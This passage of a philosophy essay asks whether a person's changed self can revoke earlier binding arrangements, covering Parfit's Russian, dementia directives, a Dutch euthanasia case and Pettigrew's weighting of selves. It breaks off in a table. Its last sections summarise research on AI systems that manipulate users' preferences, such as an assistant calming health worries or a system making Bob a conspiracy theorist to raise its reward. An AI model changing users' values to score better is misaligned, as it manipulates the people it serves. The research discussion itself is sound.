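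Schofield's own theory is a greater threat to this view. He argues that people can owe duties to themselves as they are at other times, when they have different interests and ends. A person can waive such a duty only from the point of view to which it is owed, so nobody can escape it by changing their mind now. If Mara owes a duty to herself as she was before the year began, she cannot release herself by refusing now.

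Schaab doubts that release would ever be possible on this account, since Mara's earlier self would have had to waive the duty before there was a changed self for it to bind. Muñoz adds that the theory would forbid sensible tradeoffs, such as agreeing to have one's wisdom teeth out, because the person who will be in pain has not yet consented. Schofield replies that he has not said how demanding these duties are. But the theory also counts against the instruction itself. When Mara tied up her savings, she imposed a burden on a later self who could not yet agree to it.

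Schaab wants duties to oneself to be binding even though people can waive them in the present. His example is Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridicules it, and then blames himself. If destroying the painting had automatically released Francis from any duty to protect it, he would have nothing to blame himself for. Schaab concludes that release must take more than deciding to act. He cites Yuliya Kanygina, who holds that people release themselves only if they act on commitments they endorse on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado does not meet this standard, but a leading scientist may if she has thought hard about the risk and decided that the research is worth it.

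Mara seems more like the scientist, since she has spent a year reflecting and can explain her decision. But Schaab's own theory makes her case less certain. He thinks people can owe duties to themselves in a particular role. For example, someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot waive that duty just because he would rather play video games. If Mara's duty was to herself as a daughter or a sister, she may have lost the point of view from which she could waive it. Still, it would be odd for a duty to become permanent because nobody was left who cared about it.

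### The later self's own principles

In the chapter "How should we treat our future selves?" of *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) treats a person's earlier and later selves as if they were separate agents with equal moral worth, each with its own principles of action. The earlier self has more power over how the life goes, but only because it acts first. Viganò argues that this does not justify using that power to stop the later self from living by its own principles.

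She therefore holds that people must preserve for their later selves what anyone would need to pursue any set of principles, such as health, education, an income and basic rights. She calls the later self's claim to these a right to an open present, adapting the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. For example, a young athlete may train to turn professional, but she should also get an education in case she later wants a different life. A later self whose core principles have changed may veto inherited plans. Viganò thinks it should, because carrying out plans it does not share would be inauthentic.

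This gives Mara a good argument about the adviser. If the adviser helps run her affairs by her old values, she has to live partly by principles she has given up. The argument is weaker for the savings, because the trust leaves her free to live by her new principles.

Equality between the selves also does not explain why the later one should have the final say. Viganò says that each self limits the others, and she compares her conclusion with Krister Bykvist's view that past preferences count only if present ones sustain them. Dale Dorsey, whom she criticises, holds that finishing a project one no longer values can still benefit the past self who valued it. Treating the selves as separate agents raises a further difficulty. If Mara's earlier self was someone else, then the changed Mara is asking for money that someone else saved and left to her on conditions. People have a right to refuse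 conditions that govern their minds, but they do not normally have a right to receive a gift on their own terms, so Viganò's argument protects Mara's mind better than it protects her claim to the money.

### Refusing help in a crisis

This view is harder to accept when a person's life is in danger, but Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) defend it even then in *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*. Borderline personality disorder involves rapid changes of emotion and, often, impulses to self-harm. In two earlier studies in Stockholm, they found that some patients come to emergency units and agree to be admitted only if the admission is compulsory, because they fear they would otherwise leave and harm themselves. Swedish mental health law does not provide for such admissions.

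The patient is competent when she makes the request, and Lundahl and colleagues argue that she will probably still be competent when staff enforce it. People with this disorder usually understand their situation and can reason about treatment, even in a crisis. Detaining such a patient therefore means overriding a person who can decide, even if she agreed to it earlier. Detention may also lead to physical restraint or forced medication. If staff always gave priority to what she said before, she could become "a prisoner of her previous self".

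Supporters of these contracts often say that the earlier request expresses what the patient really wants. Lundahl and colleagues reply that a desire can be impulsive and destructive and still be the person's own. They suspect that people call the patient's safer wish authentic because they prefer its consequences. Similarly, someone who says that the real Mara loves her family might not treat her earlier self as the real one if the year had made her more devoted to them.

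The Swedish argument also relies on doubts about whether compulsory care helps. British guidelines advise against it for this group because it may weaken patients' ability to look after themselves, and the researchers found no evidence that admission prevents suicide. These doubts make the conclusion easier to accept, but they make the case a poor test of the principle. Lundahl and colleagues say that the benefits would have to be significantly positive to justify overruling patients who had chosen to be overruled, which seems to leave open what they would say about a treatment that clearly saved lives. The evidence about capacity is limited too, since some of it comes from small samples of patients on wards and in emergency units.

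### Why altering a mind needs more justification

Mara's refusal matters more for some kinds of reversion than for others. She loses the use of some money if the bank keeps her savings, but if somebody changes her values back against her will, she loses the beliefs and commitments she would use to judge everything else, including whether the change was right.

A mistaken restraint is also easier to correct, because Mara can go to the bank with new evidence, find a lawyer or come back next year. After a successful alteration she would no longer object, so the people who ordered it would need to be much more certain beforehand.

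Viganò's theory supports the same conclusion. She thinks there is a moral reason against suicide, which other reasons may outweigh, because suicide leaves the later self no chance to pursue its principles. A forced reversion would keep Mara alive, but on Viganò's account a change in core principles produces a different practical agent, so the agent who now objects would have no further chance to live by her principles. Keeping the savings in trust would only make it more expensive for her to live by them.

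Consent given in advance may not make up for this. Muñoz suggests that some duties are too important for anyone to waive, at least for trivial reasons, so that torturing someone for fun wrongs them even if they agreed to it. Forced reversion could plausibly be another thing that a person cannot authorise others to do to them later over their competent objection, although it is not torture and Mara had serious reasons for agreeing to it. Ruck Keene describes a related limit in English law, where an advance decision can refuse a treatment but can never require one.

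The capacity view can accept that psychiatrists alter patients' minds by force when they medicate mania, because the drugs are meant to restore a patient's lost ability to weigh things. Mara still has that ability, so reversing her values would only replace the conclusions she has used it to reach. Even so, a restraint lasting decades might harm Mara more than a small, temporary change in her mood.

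### When manipulation succeeds

The main objection to giving the present self a veto is that it protects manipulation best when the manipulation is most thorough. Suppose the adviser persuaded Mara to give up on her family because the company that runs the adviser wanted her savings. If the adviser had done this clumsily, she might feel confused or torn, and might ask for help herself. Because it did this well, she is calm, articulate and sure that she doesn't want to revert. The manipulation produced her refusal, but the veto lets that refusal override her instruction, which then fails in just the kind of case for which a cautious person might write one.

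Defenders can reply that a refusal produced by manipulation is not really the person's own. The law similarly distinguishes undue influence from ordinary influence. Ruck Keene quotes Lord Justice Staughton, who observed in a 1992 case about a refusal of treatment that every decision results from some influence. Staughton said that influence is undue if it persuades patients to depart from their own wishes to an extent that the law regards as undue, and that he could suggest no more precise test. The UN Committee emphasizes a person's present will, but it also asks states to protect people from supporters who deceive or manipulate them.

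This reply works best when pressure leaves the person's own wishes intact. A patient whose relative has bullied her into refusing blood may still want it, and a doctor who speaks to her alone may find this out. But the adviser has changed what Mara wants. She would endorse her refusal on reflection, so she would pass Kanygina's test as well. To show that she has departed from her own wishes, someone would have to compare her with her earlier self and judge how she changed, which is a matter for tests of manipulation. The view would also no longer be that the present self may always refuse, because someone other than Mara would decide when her refusal counts.

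A better reply is that the earlier self may have been manipulated too. Mara's relatives might have pressed her to sign because they hoped to inherit the savings. A religious group might persuade its members to sign irrevocable promises of loyalty while they are young and devoted. If a later refusal could never cancel such a document, a manipulator would need to succeed only once, on the day of the signing, and the victim could not free herself after recognizing the manipulation. If HE's refusal of blood had been irrevocable, her doctors would have had to follow it even after she had left the faith it was based on.

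This shows that taking away the present self's veto has its own dangers, but it does not help a person whose later self is the one under someone's influence. In that case, defenders of the veto can recommend acting against the manipulator. A court could stop the company from receiving Mara's savings, or order it to repair the adviser and tell her what it did, without anyone trying to change her mind back. Courts already set aside gifts and contracts obtained by undue influence. Staughton thought those cases did not apply to medical treatment. This distinction is useful here because it allows someone to protect Mara's money on grounds that would not justify altering her.

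If Mara learned how the adviser had influenced her, she might reconsider. She might also decide that the adviser had been right about her family, whatever its motives. On the view that the present self may always refuse, nobody could then order her reversion, even with proof that the company had set out to change her. This is a serious drawback of the rule. It seems acceptable where the alternative is to alter a competent person's mind by force, but much less so where the alternative is to keep some money in a bank while someone finds out what happened.

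## The view that the earlier self keeps its authority

Anyone who thinks Mara's instruction should hold against her present refusal has to explain why a clear-headed person cannot cancel an arrangement she made herself. Derek Parfit offered an explanation in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and repeated it with small changes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It does not depend on finding fault with the later person's judgement.

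### Parfit's Russian

A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise not to consent, even if he changes his mind and asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only a corrupted later self. In middle age he does ask for her consent, and tells her he releases her from the promise.

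Most people believe that someone of sound mind can waive any promise made to them. Parfit compares this to the case of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. A promise never to give a smoker cigarettes, even if he begs, is different because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian's wife cannot say that her husband's judgement is clouded, because Parfit stipulates that she finds nothing wrong with it. She can think she is still bound by her promise only if she believes that her husband is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made it.

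Parfit finds that sense in his account of what a person's survival involves. Some psychological connections are direct, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or an intention and the action that carries it out. "Connectedness" is the holding of these direct connections, and it comes in degrees. "Continuity" needs only an overlapping chain of them. A man who remembers nothing of a day twenty years ago is still continuous with himself on that day if, on every day in between, he remembered the day before. The landowner is continuous with the young socialist, but may be only weakly connected to him. Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly give it less weight, as people do with duties to distant relatives.

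Weak connections affect the two sides of a promise differently. If the person who made the promise has changed a great deal, the obligation may be weaker. It is not clear that they could have prevented this by promising on behalf of their later selves, because people can bind only themselves. The person receiving a promise can guard against their own change by asking the other to promise to help "you and all your later selves". The Russian instead asked his wife to make her promise only to his present self. Parfit compares her position to that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. Nobody can release her, because the self who could have done so is gone.

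In his notes to the 1973 paper, Parfit says that he speaks of successive selves only to mark weakened connections, not to report the discovery of a new kind of thing. He also distinguishes using the phrase to describe the weakening from using it to claim that the weakening matters morally. The wife needs the moral claim, because her husband loses the power to release her only if the change in him is important enough, and calling him a later self cannot show that it is.

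Parfit's best support for the wife is that she does not choose what she believes. By contrast, a bank robber who blames this morning's robbery on his past self is making an excuse. The wife loves the young man she married and feels that giving in would betray him. Her refusal is understandable, but her husband could accept that she is sincere and still ask why her loyalty should decide what happens to his land.

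### Beck's reply

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promising for the sake of argument and tries to show that it does not support the wife. If one self cannot bind another, the young man cannot sign away an inheritance that will belong to his later self. He can give away only land he inherits while he is still a socialist, and then he would not want to revoke the document.

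Beck adds that the wife has aged too. Parfit wrote that he could remember very little of his experiences from twenty years before. If twenty years can produce a new self in the husband, they may have done the same in the wife, and she would then no longer be bound by her younger self's promise. If she is only partly changed, she is still partly bound. But the husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to the whole of him, "not only to the socialist aspect". Beck concludes that he keeps some power to release her, and that no one can say whether this cancels what remains of her obligation. Beck also asks whether she is still married, because the document gives its power to his wife, and she is his widow if the loss of his ideals counts as his death.

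The point about marriage seems the weakest of these. Parfit says only that we may apply some of our principles to one self in a series, so he can still apply marriage and property law to whole persons. The point about the wife's age depends on the couple. Parfit had in mind a case where the receiver of a promise changes much more than the maker, and Beck grants that the wife, unlike her husband, has kept her ideals.

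Beck is more persuasive about the connections that remain. Parfit treats connectedness as a matter of degree, yet says that the wife can never be released from her promise. This requires him to let the young man decide which of his own traits are essential, and it isn't obvious that a person has the authority to declare in advance that he will cease to exist if his politics change. It would fit Parfit's theory better to say that the husband's release counts for less than it would have a year after the wedding.

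A partial answer to the objection about the land is that the wife's promise binds only her own conduct. But a promise cannot entitle her to withhold what belongs to someone else. If she had promised a dying man to keep back his son's wages, the son would still be owed them. Whether she may withhold the land therefore depends on whether the young man was entitled to give it away before he owned it. Mara is in a stronger position, because her savings were already hers when she put them in trust. The adviser's future management of her affairs is more like the case of the Russian's estates, since it concerns things her earlier self never had.

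### When nobody is left to give release

Parfit's comparison with the dead suggests that the wife's obligation is permanent, which could have strange results. If the peasants had since acquired better land elsewhere, and the document would now only enrich a corrupt official, the young man would surely have released his wife. But by Parfit's reasoning he no longer exists in the sense that matters, and the older man cannot speak for him.

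The promise may also lapse. This is plausible when it was only for the benefit of the person who received it. The Russian's promise was also for the peasants, who still need the land. Mara's instruction had more than one purpose. Keeping her savings in trust may still protect her relatives, if she would otherwise have given the money to strangers. But she was also afraid of becoming a person to whom family did not matter, and that has happened whether or not the bank releases the money.

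The power of release might instead pass to a representative, such as a person the earlier self appointed, as the Russian in effect appointed his wife, or a record or copy of the earlier self that others could consult. A representative could take account of the case of the corrupt official. This arrangement seems better than a permanent obligation or an automatic lapse, because it lets someone ask what the promise was for. But a representative cannot add to the earlier self's authority, and a weak connection between the earlier and later selves reduces that authority too.

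Discussing paternalism, Parfit holds that we ought to prevent people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He is concerned there with great harm imposed for no good reason, but the principle also limits what the young socialist may do. The argument for his authority depends on his being only weakly connected to the landowner, so that the landowner cannot release the wife from her promise. But if the connection is that weak, the socialist is making arrangements for a life that is hardly his own. A closer connection would strengthen his claim to govern that life, but the landowner would then seem close enough to him to release her.

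The difficulty matters less for property. As the objection to Viganò's account suggested, an earlier self who is almost a stranger still has the claims of a donor who attaches conditions to a gift. Those claims cover what he owned, but not how the later person thinks or lives.

### Critical interests and the happy patient

Dementia raises the same conflict in hospitals and nursing homes. Precedent autonomy is the claim that a person's earlier competent wishes keep authority over what others do to them later. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended it in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the example of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) quotes a medical student who knew Margo and remembered her as one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin imagined that she had signed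 a directive while competent, asking not to be kept alive in that condition. He strongly suggested that others ought to follow it.

His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests concern what makes a life good by the person's own standards, such as close relationships, achievements and living up to an ideal. As Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Dworkin thought that people can be mistaken about what is valuable, but that nothing makes a person's life better in this sense unless they endorse it. On his view, when someone can no longer form a view of their life as a whole, others should look to the views that person used to hold. Margo's pleasure is real, but for Dworkin her critical interests outweigh it, so following the directive is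 good for her.

Dworkin also appealed directly to autonomy. We respect people's choices even when they cause themselves harm, as with smokers who know the risks. According to *The problem of value change*, Dworkin concluded from this that autonomy matters for more than its contribution to welfare. He thought it protects people's ability to live by their own character and convictions. In his view, Margo has lost that ability, so we should respect the choices she made while she still had it.

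The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied on behalf of the current patient, arguing that a person's interests depend on their present physical and mental capacities. Privacy and dignity may be essential to the welfare of most competent adults, but she thinks it makes no sense to say they affect patients who can no longer understand them. Dresser also warns that people who write directives may wrongly predict what living with dementia will be like. If Margo's earlier self expected to be miserable, she based her instruction on a mistake.

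This reply seems right about mistaken predictions, but less so about interests in general. In Franklin-Hall's example, someone destroys the manuscript of a writer's last book after dementia has made the writer forget it. Many people would say this harms the writer, though he will never mind. And some people fear the loss of understanding itself, so telling them they will be content does not address their reason for signing.

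Jaworska (1999), in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, challenges Dworkin from another direction. She argues that patients with dementia can still generate critical interests if they can still value things. On her account, valuing something requires only that a person can say what is good about it and recognise that they could be wrong. They don't need a view of their whole life. Many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's meet this standard, and she thinks others should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. In later work she lowers the threshold further, to a lasting emotional concern for something.

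One of Jaworska's examples is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had always thought it wrong to take his own life or to refuse lifesaving treatment. Alzheimer's disease took away most of his beliefs, and after his wife's death he said he was ready to die. Jaworska thinks he can still value things, so his present outlook determines what is good for him. Franklin-Hall thinks this treats the disease as a change of mind. He proposes that an old value keeps its force if the person can no longer understand why they held it, because they are then not "answerable" for having dropped it. It makes no sense to ask Mr O'Connor why he rejected his faith if he no longer understands what it was.

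Franklin-Hall applies this test value by value, so that the old convictions and the new concerns can both count. To weigh them, he suggests imagining the person as they were just before the illness, watching their present self and about to take its place, and asking what that earlier person would now want. This avoids an odd result of Jaworska's later view. Suppose that Ms Bell, at 85, happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. On Jaworska's view, her old wish does not count while she still cares about anything, so it would start to count again at 88 if she had stopped caring about everything.

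### The Dutch euthanasia case

Dutch courts have had to decide how much authority such a wish has when following it means ending a life. The woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel signed a euthanasia directive in 2012, after her diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and Mrs Cornel wrote that she never wanted to live in one. The directive first asked for euthanasia when she could no longer stay at home with her husband but was still fairly aware. In 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia when she thought the time was right.

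Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was anxious, angry or in despair for much of the time, and searched the corridors at night for her husband. About twenty times a day she told the staff that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked whether she should help her die, Mrs Cornel said that this would be going too far. Arends asked three times, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. After consulting the family, the staff and two independent doctors, Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. Mrs Cornel half rose during the injection that followed, and her son-in-law laid her back. Arends described this in her report as physical resistance, although she took it to be a reflex, and an anaesthetist later agreed that it was one.

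The bodies reviewing the case reached different conclusions, as Asscher and van de Vathorst (2019) report in *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002*. A regional review committee thought that the directive might mean euthanasia on admission to a nursing home, or at an earlier time of Mrs Cornel's choosing, and that Arends should not have gone ahead given this doubt. A disciplinary court also found the wording ambiguous and gave Arends a warning. The criminal court acquitted her in 2019, holding that Mrs Cornel's conversations with her doctors and family made her wishes clear, and that a patient who could not understand euthanasia could not confirm a request for it.

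The procurator general then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) to clarify the law. The court found no error in the acquittal. It held that doctors may interpret a directive in light of other circumstances, but the directive must specifically request euthanasia for advanced dementia in which the patient can no longer express their will. The patient must also face unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Even then, the patient's words or behaviour may rule out euthanasia if they show that the patient's condition is not the one the directive describes. In a statement on the ruling, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), the court explained that it had also set aside the disciplinary decision, because the disciplinary judges wrongly thought they could not interpret the request.

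Mrs Cornel's later words are hard for either side to use. Wijsbek and Nys argue that she did not understand what euthanasia was, so her answer to Arends was not a competent refusal. By the same reasoning, her repeated statements that she wanted to die were not a competent request, although they were evidence of how much she was suffering. The authority for what Arends did therefore had to come from the directive.

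The ruling still gives the earlier self less authority than Dworkin would. A contented Margo could not receive euthanasia under it because, as Asscher and van de Vathorst point out, Dutch law requires the earlier and present interests to agree. They would themselves follow a directive even without visible suffering. Wijsbek and Nys think that treating a patient against an earlier refusal violates autonomy, but that declining to kill a patient who once asked for it does not. Many doctors will not go as far as the law allows. Before the trial, 220 of them placed a newspaper advertisement saying that they would never perform euthanasia on a patient who was unaware of it.

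### When the changed self is competent

Dworkin's argument from welfare does not apply to Mara. It depends on the claim that Margo's critical interests survive because she never gave them up, and Wijsbek and Nys state that a directive keeps its authority only if the person has not revoked it while competent. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who contrasts dementia with the apostle Paul's conversion. Paul revoked the values he held as Saul, so they no longer determine what is good for him, whereas the values of a patient with dementia have only "disappeared beyond the horizon". Mara resembles Paul because she understands her old view of family and has rejected it.

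The argument from autonomy fails for a similar reason. Mara can still act on her convictions, so there is no need to go back to a time when she could. A defender of the earlier self might appeal instead to the value of a life that stays true to its themes. But Franklin-Hall points out that this would justify overruling any competent person to keep them faithful to their life so far, so it would count against Paul as much as against Mara.

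The replies to Dworkin apply more strongly to Mara than to the patients they were written about. If Mr O'Connor's remaining ability to value things gives his present outlook authority, Mara's much greater ability must give hers authority too. On Dresser's view, Mara's interests depend on her present capacities, which are all intact.

Franklin-Hall considers whether an observer should treat Mara's earlier and later outlooks as equals, since each rejects the other just as firmly. He answers that people make up their minds over time. To respect someone as able to revise her values, others have to treat her later judgement as replacing the earlier one, even if they think her judgement has become worse. This gives the bank and the company good reason to take Mara's refusal seriously. But the argument concerns what is good for her, and Franklin-Hall sets aside both the right to govern one's own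 life and the interests of other people, such as her relatives.

He also sets aside manipulation, which might give the earlier self some authority. His test is whether Mara can understand and reconsider what she used to value, and she might be able to do so even if the adviser had steered her. Franklin-Hall imagines a woman who loses all memory of her past in an accident but is otherwise unimpaired. She did not cause the change in her values, yet she is answerable for the ones she later adopts, because she can examine the reasons for her old ones. But the accident does not keep influencing what she reads and whom she talks to, whereas the adviser may still be choosing which considerations reach Mara. If so, she may be able to explain her old values well and still have had no fair chance to return to them.

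Of these arguments, only Parfit's was meant for a changed self with sound judgement. But Mara has changed in only one respect over one year and still remembers why she signed, so by Parfit's own measure she is closely connected to her earlier self and can speak for her. If the year had changed Mara too much for that, her earlier self would have had little claim to govern her life. The earlier self would have had no claim over Mara's mind, but she might still have had a donor's claim over the savings, which would give the bank a reason to hesitate before releasing them.

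## The view that no single self decides

On each of the views so far, one version of Mara has the authority to decide about her savings and her adviser. Alternatively, her earlier self and her changed self may both have a claim, and the right decision may depend on what each values and how much each should count. The bank could then give some weight to both the woman who saved the money and the one who now asks for it.

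### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018) develops this idea in detail in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He had spent years deciding whether to adopt a child. He disliked the thought of having less time for his friends, but he had seen other people's priorities reverse when they became parents, and his might too. In decision theory, people should choose according to their beliefs and values, but the theory doesn't specify which values to use when they change over the years.

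Pettigrew compares a person to an institution such as the University of Bristol, which lasts for decades while its members come and go. A person likewise consists of successive selves, and the present self is the chief executive, deciding for all of them until the next one takes over.

The chief executive can rely on their own current beliefs, because all the selves want their beliefs to be accurate and the present self can already take account of what it knows about the others. Values have no common target of this kind, so Pettigrew averages them. The value of an option *a* is

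*U*(*a*) = α₁*U*₁(*a*) + α₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + αₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

where *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how good self *i* would find the outcome and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. If the outcome is uncertain, the person works out this average for each possibility and multiplies it by how likely they now think that possibility is. The selves in the sum are the ones who would exist if the person took the option, so a choice that changes someone's values also changes who gets a say in it.

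Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves is therefore dangerous. Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between a job as a conservation officer and a job in the police, which would teach her to value conformity. Suppose all three selves would rate the conservation job at 6. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2, but the officer she would become would rate it at 18. With equal weights, police work wins by an average of 22/3 to 6, because it would give her values that the job satisfies well. By the same reasoning, a person in an oppressive society might do better to start approving of the oppression than to reduce it. Pettigrew finds some of these results monstrous. One could give no weight to selves with impermissible values, but he thinks abandoning harmless values so easily would still look like selling out.

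He therefore borrows Parfit's idea of connectedness and gives more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, including through shared values. A past self can also gain weight if it made sacrifices that benefit the present self. When Pettigrew compares values, he counts only those that bear on the decision. This matters for Mara because she is still closely connected to the woman who signed by Parfit's broad measure, but their values differ greatly on the one subject her instruction concerns.

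### Binding a later self, and being that self

Pettigrew applies the rule to a man called Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his payments to effective charities once he retires. If he opts in, he cannot reverse the decision. He now wants to opt in, but he knows that at retirement he will want the money to go to his children.

Suppose that Fernando's past and present selves rate opting in at 10 and opting out at 4, while his retired self would rate them at 2 and 9. If the retired self has weight *w* and the other selves share the rest, opting in is worth 10 − 8*w* and opting out is worth 4 + 5*w*. Fernando should bind himself if *w* is below 6/13, or about 46%. He may therefore give his later wishes some weight and still override them.

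If the retired Fernando cared far more about the money and rated opting out at 90, his values would have to get less than about 6% of the weight for the binding to go ahead. With fixed weights, a later self could always decide the outcome by wanting something intensely enough. Pettigrew replies that as the later self's values become more extreme, they move further from Fernando's present ones and so get less weight. This prevents the later self from deciding the outcome only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the higher ratings.

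The more serious difficulty for a right to revert is that Pettigrew measures closeness from the self who is deciding. On the day Mara signs, she can give little weight to the distant future self who is indifferent to family. A year later that future self is the one deciding, and the signer is the distant one. The formula that supported tying up the savings may now support releasing them, even though Mara foresaw everything that has happened. Fernando avoids this problem only because his scheme gives him no way out. Pettigrew's account can justify making a binding arrangement, but it gives the bank no neutral way to weigh the two documents.

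Requiring a person's plans to stay consistent over time would remove the conflict, and Ulysses would have nothing to argue about with his crew. But *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) explains that this requirement, together with some mild assumptions, produces a "first period dictatorship", in which the preferences held at the start decide everything afterwards. In Mara's case, the earlier self would make the whole decision, which is the result that weighing was meant to avoid.

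On Pettigrew's account, the earlier self keeps some influence because of what she gave up. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short statement of his view, he writes that the present self owes something to future selves because its decisions affect them, and perhaps to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. If Mara went without things in order to save, her changed self has a reason to consider the saver's wishes when she spends the money, which strengthens the earlier self's claim as a donor. Pettigrew also says that these duties leave a lot of freedom in setting the weights.

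Weighing also needs a common scale, since an average means little if one self's 10 is another self's 2. Philosophers dispute whether such comparisons make sense even within one life. Pettigrew concedes that his rule can rank the same options differently depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He answers that the description must cover everything that any past, present or possible future self would care about. A person thinking about parenthood might attempt such a description, but a bank deciding about Mara could hardly do so.

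### A model in which the helper can change the person

Pettigrew's characters mostly bring about their own changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI system makes the decisions, and its actions may alter the person it is trying to help. The paper's opening example is close to a Ulysses contract. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order her fast food. If its designers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, the assistant might have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because a relaxed Alice is easier to please.

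The usual model of a system making decisions over time is a Markov decision process. It describes the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five components:

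- *S*, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions open to the system.
- *T*, the probability that an action moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ), the reward that the person in cognitive state θ would assign to an action and its result.

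A person in one cognitive state can judge what happens while they are in another. For example, a sober person can have a view about how others should treat them when drunk, and once drunk, they can have a view about the rules they set when sober. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every reachable reward function.

Designers then have to choose an objective that determines whose judgement counts at each step, even if they add θ to the description of the world. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective turns the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, provided that the system can keep track of the history, but their proof does not establish which objective to choose.

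The value *r*ₜ(θ) is how good the person in state θ would find what happens at step *t*. There are *h* steps, numbered from 0.

| Objective | Expected total to maximise | Whose judgement counts |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | The person as they were at the start |
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ) | The person as they are at each step |
| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₕ) | The person as they are at the end |
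| Natural shifts reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ), averaged over the states θ likely at step *t* if the system does nothing | The person as they would have become without the system |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ⋆) | The person in one state θ⋆ that the designers select |

Each of these has some appeal. Real-time reward judges each moment by the values the person holds at that moment, and recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to it. Final reward judges everything in hindsight, by the values the person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, so a system may earn a good rating by flattery. Natural shifts reward allows for the ways a person's values change with age and experience, but is meant to exclude changes that the system caused. Privileged reward suits someone who thinks one set of values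 is correct, such as the values a person would hold with more knowledge and reflection.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, Bob has two possible cognitive states. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Once influenced, he wants it always to show them to him, even if he stops believing them. At each step, the system can either influence Bob, which puts him in the influenced state for the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state.

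The figures for influencing Bob come from the discussion of his case, and the figures for doing nothing come from an example about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically indistinguishable from Bob's.

| Whose judgement | Influence Bob | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps. Under real-time reward, natural Bob judges the first act of influence and influenced Bob judges the next two, which gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Doing nothing gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30, so the system makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. With only two steps, it would leave him alone, because influence would earn 0 and inaction 20.

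Initial reward protects Bob because, by his initial values, three steps of influence are worth −300 and inaction is still worth 30. Natural shifts reward gives the same totals, since Bob would have stayed in his natural state if the system had done nothing. Final reward protects him least, because the system can make him a believer and then score every step by the believer's values, for a total of 300. Under this objective, influence scores higher than inaction even if there is only one step.

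Maximising real-time reward becomes more dangerous over longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for one-way changes between two reward functions. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, causing the change yields more real-time reward once the horizon is long enough. Any loss to the earlier self at the moment of change is small compared with decades of contentment afterwards. Maximising real-time reward is therefore most likely to bring about lasting changes of value, which are the changes a right to revert is meant for.

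Weighting the two Bobs' ratings does not automatically help. If influenced Bob's total has weight *w* and natural Bob's has weight 1 − *w*, three steps of influence score 600*w* − 300 and inaction scores 30 − 330*w*. Influence scores higher whenever *w* is above about 35%, so equal weights would favour it. Carroll and colleagues answer the objection that natural Bob should give a rating below −100 to something he finds so objectionable by arguing that influenced Bob could then raise his own number, and so on without end. A procedure that adds up the selves' ratings favours whichever self exaggerates more. Pettigrew's idea of reducing the weight of extreme selves is one defence against this, but it needs a reference point from which to measure extremity.

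### Reverting Bob over his objection

Bob returns to his natural state when the system stops influencing him, so doing nothing can represent reversion. The AI system is then the trigger holder, and the objective is the test it applies. Suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories, his initial values were recorded before he believed them, and three steps remain. Bob objects to being changed back and rates doing nothing at −100.

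| Objective | Keep influencing Bob | Do nothing for three steps | Does the system revert him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | −300 | 30 | Yes |
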